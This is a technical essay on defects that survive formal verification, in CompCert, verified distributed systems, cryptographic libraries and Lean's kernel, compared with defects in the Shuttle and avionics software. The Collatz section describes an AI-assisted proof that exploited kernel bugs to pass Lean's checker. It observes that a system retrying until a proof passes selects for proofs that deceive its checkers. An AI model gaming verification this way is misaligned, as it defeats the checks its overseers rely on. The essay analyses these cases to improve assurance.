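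Nobody could tell the proved compiler from the unproved ones on this evidence alone. Regehr's reason for using CompCert anyway is that it generates faster code than GCC or Clang do with their optimisers off. He expected GCC and Clang to miscompile a few programs in a million with their optimisers on. That is consistent with the 2011 figures from Yang and colleagues, who found that LLVM 2.8, the newest version they measured, had a wrong-code rate of 0.0002%, or two in a million, across five optimisation settings.

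That rate was low because LLVM's developers had spent years fixing the bugs that Csmith reported, rather than because of LLVM's general quality. More recently, Regehr used YARPGen, another program generator, to test a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude model, and fixed 11 bugs. After that, tests with about 200,000 programs from each generator found no miscompilation, even though the compiler had no correctness proof and hardly any history of use.

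Other searches of the mainstream compilers still find many bugs. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM from a 72-hour campaign, though these are crashes and failed internal checks, which do less harm than silent miscompilation. SemiAnalysis' newsletter article *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes how AI agents searched LLVM's code in an afternoon, at a cost of more than $10,000, and found hundreds of plausible bugs, many of them miscompilations. Some of these may be false alarms. Even so, a rate of a few errors per million Csmith programs does not imply that LLVM has few errors.

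The case for CompCert's middle end rests mainly on the proof. The random tests matter because they found no errors in the proved optimisations, though they could have, and because they found mistakes in the processor model that the proof relies on and in the surrounding unproved code.

### Where the proof stops

Monniaux and Boulmé, who maintain their own fork of CompCert, examined the compiler for places where an error could still lead to wrong code. They found real bugs in the project's history for some of these loopholes and knew of none for the others.

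CompCert needs a formal model of C, which can differ from the official definition, a long document in English. One program declares a three-byte array `t` outside `main`. Inside `main`, it declares another `t` of four bytes and then, on the same line, an array `s` with the size of `t`. Under the standard, `s` has four bytes, but CompCert used the outer `t` and gave `s` three. The model also assumes that a request for memory never fails. In principle, a proved optimisation could therefore delete a programmer's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

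This risk is one reason seL4 does not simply use CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser's argument that the two projects use different logics and might make different assumptions about what C means. If their assumptions did differ, the two proofs could not be combined, even if each were correct.

The processor model has had more errors. The notes for version 3.5 (CompCert, 2019) describe two, one about a PowerPC register and one about how x86 processors record the result of a floating-point comparison. In both cases the generated code was right, but the developers had proved it correct against a specification that contained an error.

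A similar error could have led CompCert to generate wrong code. CompCert's abstract assembly includes shorthand instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", that unproved code later expands into several real instructions. The expansion uses some registers as scratch space, and the specification must list them all so that the compiler keeps nothing important in them. On three processor families the list was incomplete. Nothing went wrong, because CompCert happened not to store lasting values in the missing registers. But a common optimisation leaves a function's return address in its register if the function calls no others. If a programmer had added this optimisation, the proof would still have gone through, but the compiled code would have been wrong.

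Most of the bugs in the catalogue were in the expansion and printing of assembly. CompCert printed some fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a × b + c in one step, with their arguments in the wrong order. Monniaux and Boulmé's fork printed "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result, until a test with random programs caught it. The code that expanded a memory-copy instruction checked incorrectly whether two registers were the same, so it produced wrong code without warning on four processor families. CompCert's *Release 3.10* (2021) fixed this. These are simple mistakes, and Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematic tests of every case.

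CompCert also calls algorithms that nobody has proved correct. For example, assigning values to registers is hard to do well but easy to check, so an unproved program written in the language OCaml proposes an assignment and proved code checks it. Connecting the two languages can still cause problems, because a function in Coq (now called Rocq), the proof assistant behind CompCert, always returns the same result for the same input, whereas an OCaml function may not. Monniaux and Boulmé build a small example with a counter in which two calls are provably equal in Coq but give different results when the program runs.

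They report no actual bugs from the axioms that connect CompCert to outside code, but Kang and colleagues had found a false axiom in version 2.4. CompCert turns some operations on 64-bit integers into calls to helper functions, and the axiom was that the user's program never defines a function with a helper's name. The OCaml code did not check this. If a user defined a function called `__i64_dtos` that always returned 3, then converting 5.0 to an integer gave 3. The C standard reserves such names for the compiler, so the program had undefined behaviour and the result was technically legal. Kang and colleagues still reasonably considered the false axiom a bug, because a proof that relies on a false statement could establish almost anything.

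The proof assistant, Coq, has caused the least trouble of the loopholes, although it sounds the most alarming. Developers find about one critical bug a year in it on average. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that someone would trigger such a bug by accident, fail to notice, and so prove correct a faulty optimisation that also passed the tests, and they know of no case in CompCert. They suggest that academics pay too much attention to such foundations and too little to the printing of instructions.

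Fixes since 2024 fit their map quite well. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) corrects the printing of variable names that consist of a dollar sign and digits. In x86 assembly, `$100` normally means the number 100, so a variable with that name could be mistaken for a number. The release also fixes an internal error on Arm functions with many floating-point arguments. CompCert 3.17, released in February 2026, corrects the front end's handling of `switch` statements and compile-time arithmetic, as well as unsupported addressing modes on 64-bit Arm. The notes do not include the severity of these bugs or how they were found. A change in AbsInt's *CompCert Release 24.10* (2024) is harder to place because the release lists a "more conservative" analysis of pointer equality as an improvement, without indicating whether the old analysis was ever wrong.

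Monniaux and Boulmé say CompCert has many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. They cite *Toward Understanding Compiler Bugs in GCC and LLVM*, in which Sun, Le and colleagues examined about 50,000 bugs. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of proof, since GCC and LLVM support far more languages and processors and have far more users to report problems. Aviation authorities now give the proof some weight. According to the CompCert website, the compiler qualified in March 2026 for use on a computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, and for the first time the makers of critical flight software could count their use of a compiler as evidence towards certification.

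### The program that printed 2

The most instructive CompCert bug was in proved code. Large C programs consist of many files, and programmers normally compile each file separately and then link the results. CompCert had always allowed this, but its theorem covered only programs in a single file. Kang and colleagues set out to prove that separate compilation was correct as well, and found that in version 2.4 it was not. This is their example with shorter names:

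```
/* a.c */
int n;
extern int *const p;
int main() {
    n = 1;
    *p = 0;
    printf("%d\n", n + n);
}

/* b.c */
extern int n;
int *const p = &n;
```

The first line of `a.c` creates an integer `n`. In the second line, `extern` means that another file may supply `p`, and `const` means that `p` never changes. The type `int *` makes `p` a pointer, a variable that holds the address of an integer. The file `b.c` sets `p` to the address of `n`, so the program should print 0.

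| Line in `main` | Correct effect | Result of CompCert 2.4's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| `n = 1;` | `n` becomes 1 | `n` is 1 |
| `*p = 0;` | `p` points to `n`, so `n` becomes 0 | `p` does not point to `n`, so `n` is still 1 |
| `printf("%d\n", n + n);` | Prints 0 | The compiler replaces `n + n` with 2 |

The error came from the value analysis, which works out what each variable may contain so that later passes can simplify the program. CompCert compiled `a.c` without access to `b.c`. The analysis found no initial value for the constant `p`, so it treated `p` as uninitialised and therefore unable to point to `n`. That reasoning is sound for a program in a single file, because no other file could give `p` a value.

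To prove the stronger theorem, Kang and colleagues needed the analysis to be monotone. This means that it must never draw a more definite conclusion about a variable from part of a program than it would from the whole. The analysis violated this requirement for `p`. From `a.c` alone, it concluded that `p` held no defined value, which is the most definite result it can give. From both files, it would have concluded only that `p` held some address. The proof therefore failed, and the researchers used the failure to construct a program that printed 2.

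CompCert (2015) fixed the bug in version 2.5 by ignoring `const` on any variable that another file may define. Extending the proof to separate compilation took less than two person-months, much of it spent understanding the existing proof. The extension was trivial for 13 of the 19 passes, because those passes treat each file independently. The official proof first covered separate compilation in version 2.7, in June 2016, eight years after the first public release.

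CompCert's value analysis was verified, yet it produced wrong code for a short, legal program. Monniaux and Boulmé write that none of the problems they found were in the verified parts of CompCert, which is true only in the sense that the analysis met its theorem, much as the seL4 kernel met its specification while a cache instruction could crash it. Suppose a safety case in 2014 had included the leaf claim that compilation preserves the meaning of the program, with CompCert's proof as evidence. The proof was valid, but it did not cover compiling files one at a time. Nearly all engineers compile that way, and this would have been a defeater for the claim.

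### What each method could reach

Csmith could not have found this bug because it writes each program as a single file. A tester could have changed that in an afternoon, but would first have had to suspect a problem in how files are linked. Kang and colleagues did not need that suspicion to find the bug, because their attempt at a stronger proof had to cover every pass and every analysis, including the faulty one. The false axiom turned up in the same way.

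Proof could not have found the bug that printed "nand" as "and", because no theorem covered the printing step. Random tests caught it because they exercise the whole chain of tools through to the finished program, including the parts that are not proved. They can also find errors that the theorem permits. In a reply to Regehr's post, Leroy wrote that after he added 64-bit integers, Csmith found "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in which the back end stopped with an internal error.

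Neither random testing nor the proof could find the incomplete lists of scratch registers. The compiler's output was correct, so no test could fail, and the proof assumed the lists were correct. Finding such an error requires someone to compare the specification with what the instructions do. Of the three methods, only expert reading also produced a list of places to look next, and the later fixes suggest it was a good list. Its weakness is that the readers decide what counts as a problem. As a small example, Monniaux and Boulmé reported no axiom bugs several years after Kang and colleagues had described one.

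Newer projects have begun to combine the methods from the start. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes three bugs that tests exposed during the development of a proved compiler. Two would have made the proof fail later, when they would have taken more work to fix. The proof might well have missed the third, because the compiler stored values in register x18, which macOS reserves on Arm processors, and a proof about the processor alone need not cover the operating system's rules. *Keel* (2026) reports a test of a proved program that checks safety certificates for code entering an operating-system kernel. Its developers gave 64 million altered certificates to Keel and to an older, unproved checker. Keel never crashed or misused memory, while the test exposed five bugs in the older checker, two of which no other method had found.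 The proof also made disagreements easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues had to infer the right answer from the majority of compilers' outputs, but whenever the old checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, Keel's developers knew that either the old checker was wrong or the step lay outside Keel's specification.

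## Defects in other verified systems and in proof checkers

seL4 and CompCert are unusual. Specialists have looked after both for well over a decade and outsiders have searched both hard, so they may be a poor guide to verified software in general. Researchers have since searched research prototypes, commercial libraries and even the programs that check proofs. They found errors in much the same places, although few of these projects keep such good records.

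### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs one service on several computers, called replicas, so that the service keeps running if one crashes. The replicas follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on the order of requests even when messages arrive late, twice or not at all. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so they are good candidates for formal verification.

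*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The proofs of IronFleet and Verdi are meant to establish linearizability, which means that the replicas behave like a single machine handling one request at a time. Chapar's proof is meant to establish a weaker property, causal consistency, which means that if a client can see an effect, it can also see its cause.

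The researchers read the source code and specifications, worked out what each system assumed, and guessed which assumptions might fail. They tested the guesses with a tool that reordered and duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short, and returned spurious operating system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked the three systems for bugs already reported in unverified ones.

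The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or under the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The search lasted more than eight months and specifically included the protocols, where they found no errors.

Most of the shim bugs came from ordinary misunderstandings about networks and disks. Verdi used line breaks and spaces to separate commands but didn't stop a client from putting them inside a key. A client could therefore insert a second command into the first, and the server then paired later replies with the wrong requests. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

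Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can drop or duplicate packets. In one test, client B read a request and wrote a reply. A duplicate of an older packet then overwrote the request, and client C saw the reply without the request, which causal consistency forbids. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. That is correct, but it does not protect clients when the network behaves differently. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, had no shim bugs.

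One of the eleven shim-layer bugs was a crash in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a proved function. A replica that has fallen behind asks the leader for the entries it missed, and the function that collects them calls itself once per entry. When a replica was more than 500,000 requests behind, these nested calls used up the stack, a limited area of memory, and crashed the leader. The replica could then crash each new leader in the same way until the whole service was down. The bug did not contradict the proof, which did not cover memory use.

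The specification bugs had not yet caused any wrong results. IronFleet ignores duplicate requests, so a client that resends "add one" does not add two, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that linearizability, as they understood it, does not include the missing guarantee. Either way, an application could easily have relied on that unproved guarantee. In Chapar, a sample program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. It tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

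The three tool bugs were cruder, and none was in the code that reasons about proofs. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier on each file but stopped reading the output at the error count, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its 64-bit program came with 32-bit libraries. Together, these two bugs made the build program accept anything, including a program that asserted a falsehood. The third bug was in Boogie, one of the verifier's components. If a user interrupted a proof on Linux or macOS, the tool reported that the files had passed.

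The researchers found no protocol errors in eight months, which is some evidence that the verified systems have few or none. They also sampled a year of confirmed bug reports from four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, and each system had at least one. The researchers warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. But the sample shows that people do find protocol errors when they exist, and the researchers found much more obscure faults elsewhere in the verified systems.

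Their explanation is that a proved component can violate a proved property only if a mistake in the code coincides with a mistake in the specification or the verifier that hides it. This is persuasive, but in the same sample about 2% of the bugs were in protocols and about 70% were in storage and management tools, so a protocol proof would protect little of a large system.

The boundary between proved and unproved code is small, usually a few hundred lines in these systems. The researchers' test kit, which targeted this boundary and the tools, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One part of the kit tests specifications by disabling random parts of a program and checking whether the proof still succeeds. On three IronFleet functions, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to rediscover the missing guarantee about duplicates.

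### What happens after release

Developers may take less care over the edges of a prototype than over those of a product. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 verified systems in actual use, chosen from 65 candidates. They include British air-traffic software and the controls of a driverless airport shuttle in Paris. Twenty-two of the teams behind these systems had to depend on some unproved element.

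The survey's clearest case of a defect in use is CoCon, a website for managing submissions to academic conferences. Its proofs cover the core of the program and concern confidentiality, such as who may learn what about a paper. Two conferences used it, with about 70 and 110 users. During the second, a bug turned up in the web interface around the proved core that made privacy violations possible. In Ironclad Apps, a set of verified network applications, manual inspection revealed three errors in the specifications, and the team also found a bug in its verification tools.

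Beyond these cases, the survey has little information about defects found after release, partly because teams mostly publish their successes. Huang and colleagues struggled to find out how projects had updated their software and whether anyone had proved the new versions, and they could confirm that only 21 of the 32 systems were still active. Many teams seem to stop auditing once the first proof is complete. The British air-traffic project is an exception, since its developers had to prove every change before adding it. For many of the other systems, the lack of reported defects may only mean that nobody recorded them.

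The extended version of the survey, by Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), lists the software on which each proof depends. For HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, the list has nine programs, including the proof tool, the compilers and the operating system. Only two of the nine, HACL* itself and CompCert, have been formally verified.

### Searches by AI agents

Newer searches for defects are much faster. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem alone would also hold for functions that left the data unchanged, but further proofs cover the compression format.

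The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the lean-zip library that April. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent searching for bugs would not give up on the assumption that the code was perfect. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on past attacks on zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the library's own code.

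It did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. The part that reads ZIP archives had no theorems, and it used the size stated in a file's header without checking it. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the machine had, and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside n + 24. When n was close to 2⁶⁴, the limit for a 64-bit integer, the sum wrapped round to about 23, and the program could then write far more data than the space could hold. This is the same kind of overflow as the binary search bug, and it was in code that every version of Lean 4 had included until then.

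The 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the proofs than they look. The archive reader had no theorems, but its own code was also free of memory errors because Lean prevents most of them. The agent credited Lean's type system for this. Fuzzers of this kind also detect crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed a wrong answer. The theorem is much better evidence than the fuzzing that decompression recovers the original data.

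AI agents can also write specifications. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, Katsura, Memarian and Sewell (2026) had an agent based on OpenAI's Codex write and refine an executable specification for pKVM, the hypervisor that keeps Android's virtual machines apart. The specification describes in C what the code should do, so people can test the code against it without a full proof. The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's. Every bug that the agent classed as serious was real. The work took less than a month of human time and a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

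pKVM has no complete proof, so these bugs had not survived one. The result matters for verified software because writing a specification was long a job for scarce experts. If agents can do it cheaply, developers can test the unproved code around a proof against a precise statement of what the proof expects.

A second tool can find problems even after experts have written and checked a specification. Arm's Realm Management Monitor is firmware that protects virtual machines' memory under the company's Confidential Computing Architecture. According to slides by Vafeiadi Bila (2024), Arm's engineers translated the published PDF specification for the proof assistant HOL4, proved an invariant about it, and checked the C code with a tool called CBMC. *Verifying components of Arm Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) reports that another checker found further "specification failures".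 That phrase could cover code that breaks the specification as well as errors in the specification itself, so the case is better evidence for using a second tool than for any claim about whether the code or the specification was wrong. Vafeiadi Bila also notes that many chip makers were already targeting version 1.1 of the specification while the published version was 1.0.

### The dispute over verified cryptography

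In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of Arm machine. Cryspen had proved parts of libcrux correct, but not the fallback code that contained the fault, which runs on processors that lack special instructions for the SHA-3 hash function.

*On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptography auditing firm Symbolic Software, publicly accused Cryspen of fixing this fault without telling users and listed five more defects in its libraries. One was another overflow. Messages encrypted under the same key need different sequence numbers, but the library stored the number in 32 bits and compared it with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the number would have returned to zero, which can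 let an attacker read the messages. In another case, a verified routine correctly returned an error for a damaged message, but the unverified code around it crashed the program because the line that would have handled the error correctly was commented out. Not all five defects were serious. One reduced the number of possible keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which Symbolic Software concedes is still secure.

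In Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) accepted that verified libraries have bugs but argued that they cluster in unproved code. He had written the faulty fallback himself and tested it only on newer machines, which never ran it. He reported that HACL*, a library he helped create that is used in Firefox and Linux, has 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly, plus 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years, the team had twice found errors in the library's specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Users had more often found bugs in the unproved C, which is little more than 1% of the total. He wrote that in libcrux, "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far.

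Symbolic Software answered the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). "CE Labs" in the title refers to Cryspen. Later that month, another Symbolic Software post (2026) described two places where libcrux violated the official standard for ML-DSA, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. In one, a check that the standard requires had no effect. Cryspen fixed both in March and credited the finder. The post also described a wrong specification that made some of the proofs' axioms false.

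*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) brings the firm's findings together and counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unproved code. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the encryption of the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi places the other four in "formally verified specification and proof code". They include a wrong constant and a missing mathematical step in the specification of ML-KEM, a scheme for agreeing on keys.

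Both sides have an interest in the dispute, and their claims are more compatible than their tone suggests. Bhargavan is referring to the running code, whereas Kobeissi's four errors are in the statements and proofs about that code. But the errors still matter, because nobody can prove that correct code meets a wrong specification unless the proof assumes something false. Each error therefore implies that the code is also wrong, that part of the proof is missing, or that the proof rests on a false assumption. In all three cases, the library had less assurance than a user would expect from the words "formally verified".

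Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, and large differences in how the two projects document and manage them. Cryspen has since begun to revise its documentation. It also promises, in the security policy of *libcrux 0.0.3*, a security advisory for every release that fixes a bug, starting in February 2026.

### Why proof checkers have a small kernel

All these guarantees depend on the program that checks the proof. A proof assistant such as Lean includes a large amount of code that helps people write proofs, by filling in missing details or searching for the next step. Mistakes there should be harmless. The helpful code has to produce a complete, detailed proof, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of the logic. Users need to trust the kernel but not the rest. (It has no connection with an operating-system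 kernel like seL4, except that in both cases the designers kept the critical part small.)

IronFleet's tools had no such division. Its verifier, Dafny, passes proof obligations to Boogie, which passes them to the automatic solver Z3. The result depends on all three tools and on the scripts that connect them.

The extended survey by Huang and colleagues describes the most thorough attempt to prove a proof checker correct, a prover called Milawa. It has a stack of increasingly capable versions, each verified by the one below, and the simplest was proved correct in HOL4. HOL4 itself has not been proved correct, so people still have to trust it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

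### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that had no declared gaps and passed Lean's kernel.

De Moura, Lean's chief architect, traced the error to the kernel's handling of inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its values: a list, for instance, is either empty or an item followed by another list. One type can also appear inside another, as in a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The disproof exploited this in four steps:

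1. It declared a type nested inside another type that had an unused parameter, a slot that none of the type's values refer to.
2. To process the nested type, the kernel built a simplified copy of it. The unused parameter did not appear in the copy.
3. The kernel checked the copy, so it never inspected the expression that filled the missing slot. That expression broke Lean's typing rules.
4. From the invalid expression, the proof derived a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

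Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the expression in step 3. The disproof bypassed the front end by using Lean's programming features to send the declaration straight to the kernel. A mathematician would be very unlikely to do that by accident.

Lean users who want more assurance can run a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Unlike the kernel, nanoda inspected the expression in the missing slot. But the version that first checked the disproof was a week old and had its own bug. It did not verify the name of a structure's type when an expression extracted a field from that structure. The invalid expression was of this kind, so nanoda accepted it.

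Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

It is odd that one proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become good enough to find such bugs.

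Afterwards, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The system found more programming mistakes, which took six patches to fix. As with the Collatz bug, a proof could trigger these mistakes only by bypassing the front end, and nanoda caught all of them.

### What a second checker adds

The audit is good evidence for running nanoda as a second check. Nanoda did not share those bugs in Lean, so it would have rejected a proof that exploited any one of them. A current copy would have rejected even the false disproof. De Moura concludes that users need up-to-date versions of both programs.

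The audit, however, looked for faults in only one checker. It did not look for proofs that both would wrongly accept, and the Collatz case shows that such a proof can exist. Two checkers with different bugs protect strongly against accidental errors, because an accidental error is unlikely to trigger bugs in both. They protect less against a person or an AI system that keeps trying until a proof passes, because that process selects for proofs that both checkers wrongly accept. Separate counts of each checker's bugs therefore cannot show how often the two would fail together.

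A third checker, lean4lean, was not fully independent of the official kernel. Its code for inductive types was translated from the kernel's and had the same bug. This is a common-mode failure, in which two safeguards fail on the same case. Lean4lean's developer is building a proof that it implements Lean's logic correctly, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that finishing it would have exposed the error.

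Extra checkers also cannot help with a misstated theorem, because all of them would accept a valid proof of it.

### Where the errors were

The table sorts the errors into the four classes from the start of the discussion. A dash means that the sources report none.

| System | Specification errors | Verification assumptions | Unproved code | Proof tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | – | 1 (enough stack memory) | 7 | – |
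| Chapar | 1 | – | 3 | – |
| IronFleet | 1, disputed | – | – | 3 |
| Ironclad Apps | 3 | – | – | 1 |
| CoCon | – | – | 1 | – |
| lean-zip | – | – | 2, one of them in Lean's runtime | – |
| pKVM (no complete proof) | – | – | 4 | – |
| Arm's Realm Management Monitor | Number and class unclear | – | Number and class unclear | – |
| HACL* | 2 | – | Several | – |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Cryspen) | 2 | 2 | 9 | – |
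| Lean's kernel and nanoda | – | – | – | 2, and more from the AI audit |

The two assumptions listed for Cryspen's libraries are a matter of judgement. One is the false axioms about how certain processor instructions behave. The other is a false proof about converting data to bytes. A sound checker would accept a false result only if the proof assumed something false, so a false assumption is the most likely explanation.

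Of the 44 errors with a definite count, 26 were in unproved code, much as with seL4 and CompCert. The count of nine specification errors is probably too low. A bug in unproved code often causes a crash or a failed decryption, and a fuzzer can find it without anyone understanding the program. A specification error may have no visible effect until a programmer makes a mistake that the specification wrongly allows. Where the method is on record, people found specification errors by reading the specification or by deliberately adding bugs to the program to see whether the proof would fail, and few projects routinely do either.

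## Defects found in long-reviewed code without proofs

Most critical software has no machine-checked proof. Its makers rely on reading and testing, and a few have kept careful records of what those methods missed. The records from spaceflight and aviation give a baseline for intensive human review. In 2026, much stronger AI models began to search other programs that people had reviewed for decades, which tested how much those reviewers had missed.

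### Space Shuttle flight software

The Space Shuttle's main flight program throttled the engines, steered the spacecraft and guided its landing. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that the program had about 420,000 lines of code and a support staff of about 275. When the staff found a fault, they removed it, identified its cause, corrected the weakness in their process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. They also recorded how long the fault had existed and why nobody had caught it sooner.

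*Space Shuttle GPCF* (Ogletree, 2001) reports an average of fewer than 0.1 defects per 1,000 modified lines over the previous five years. Ogletree worked for United Space Alliance, the contractor that maintained the program. The average includes only defects found by then. A typical release modified 2–3% of the program.

*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that at the time of the Challenger disaster in January 1986, the program still contained more than 300 errors that people would find over the next 25 years. If the program was about as long then as it was in the 1990s, that is at least 0.7 errors per 1,000 lines, which is higher than Ogletree's figure. The two figures are compatible because Ogletree's covers newly changed code in a later period and Orr's covers the whole program. Nobody could have given Orr's figure in 1986, because it took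 another 25 years of work to find the errors.

NASA classed an error as severity 1 if it could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew, however unlikely the circumstances. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports 16 such errors in released versions since 1981. Eight were in code that flew, although no flight met the conditions that would have triggered them. IBM, which developed the software at the time, had found about 98% of all errors before release. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) reports 17 severity 1 errors in releases up to 1999, ten of which flew.

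Many of these errors needed a rare combination of events. In September 1981, the crew of the second Shuttle flight were in a simulator practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers froze. Orr explains that the third engine had failed about one second after the second engine, restarting a procedure that was still setting itself up. The first flight had carried the same error. Another error in the same part of the program flew on 24 missions before a test exposed it in March 1986. For this second error, switching to the backup computer would not have helped.

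Human reviewers were poorly placed to catch such errors. The National Research Council found that inspections paid little attention to abnormal situations, such as several failures at once. It cited an earlier study for NASA that estimated that better treatment of rare conditions could have avoided more than two-thirds of the most severe failures in late testing.

The inspections also compared the code with its requirements but seldom questioned the requirements. In 1992 the computers on the Shuttle Endeavour could not complete a calculation needed to meet the Intelsat satellite, because the program mixed numbers of different precision. An IBM engineer pointed out that the code matched the requirements exactly, so the error was in the specification. Intermetrics, a contractor that reviewed the software independently of IBM, had already built a tool that listed more than 3,400 such mixtures.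 To save money, the Shuttle program limited detailed study of them to safety-critical functions, which left out the calculation that failed.

Zelkowitz and Rus count ten severity 1 errors that flew, nine of which date from before independent review began in 1988. They credit the reviewers with raising 80 serious issues that called for changes to the software. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the reviewers' independence. Orr reports that IBM also audited the whole program after Challenger for errors similar to past ones, and that new computers later allowed far more testing.

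Orr also reports that NASA estimated the risk of a software error causing a catastrophe during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight and 1 in 4,400 for a flight near the end of the program. The first estimate includes the chance that the ejection seats would fail to save the crew. Both figures come from a risk model, but they quantify how safe software with hundreds of errors can be.

### Certified avionics

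Civil aviation authorities certify aircraft software under guidance called DO-178B. Level A, the strictest level, applies where a failure could be catastrophic. Unlike Level B, it requires tests that exercise each condition within a decision.

*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) describes an examination of British military aircraft software after its developers had finished it. The programs ran from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled systems such as engines, fuel and brakes. The analysts used static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and combined tools with independent reading. They found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code.

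German concludes that static analysis finds problems that even the most extensive testing misses. This is plausible, but many anomalies may also have survived testing because they were harmless. Only about 1% had safety implications, and the analysts found surprising amounts of dead code, which never runs. Independent reading was the most productive technique and found about 60% of the anomalies.

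| Software | Defects per 1,000 lines | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, about 1996 to 2001 | Under 0.1 | Known defects, divided by the number of modified lines |
| Shuttle, 1986 | At least 0.7 | Errors found over the next 25 years, divided by an approximate total length |
| Military avionics in C | 26 to 167 on average | All anomalies from static analysis |
| Military avionics in Ada | 25 on average | All anomalies from static analysis |
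| Military avionics in SPARK | 4 on average | All anomalies from static analysis |

The rows count such different things that they cannot be used to rank the programs. If the 1% share held for Ada, a typical 100,000-line Ada program would have about 25 anomalies with safety implications, and the same program in SPARK, the language Philipp's AI agents used, would have about four. Even the best conventional methods evidently leave some dangerous errors.

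### AI searches of old code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is particularly good at finding security flaws, and gave a limited group of organisations access to it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used the model to search for flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave an AI agent a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, identified a possible vulnerability and ran the program to check it. The team assigned each agent a different file, starting with those that the model rated most likely to contain flaws. A final agent screened out trivial reports.

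These searches work as a natural experiment because a new reviewer examined old code while other conditions stayed roughly the same. Each old flaw that turned up was one that earlier reviewers had missed or had never been in a position to see.

The best-controlled comparison covered about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that continually fuzzes important software. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a test can feed data into a program. Two earlier Claude models each caused at most about 275 crashes. Mythos Preview caused about 600, and in ten cases it took full control of a fully patched program. Even if it repeated every crash from the better of the two earlier runs, it also caused crashes at some 300 entry points where that run had found nothing. An audit by the earlier model would have cleared those 300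 because of the model's limits, even though the code was defective.

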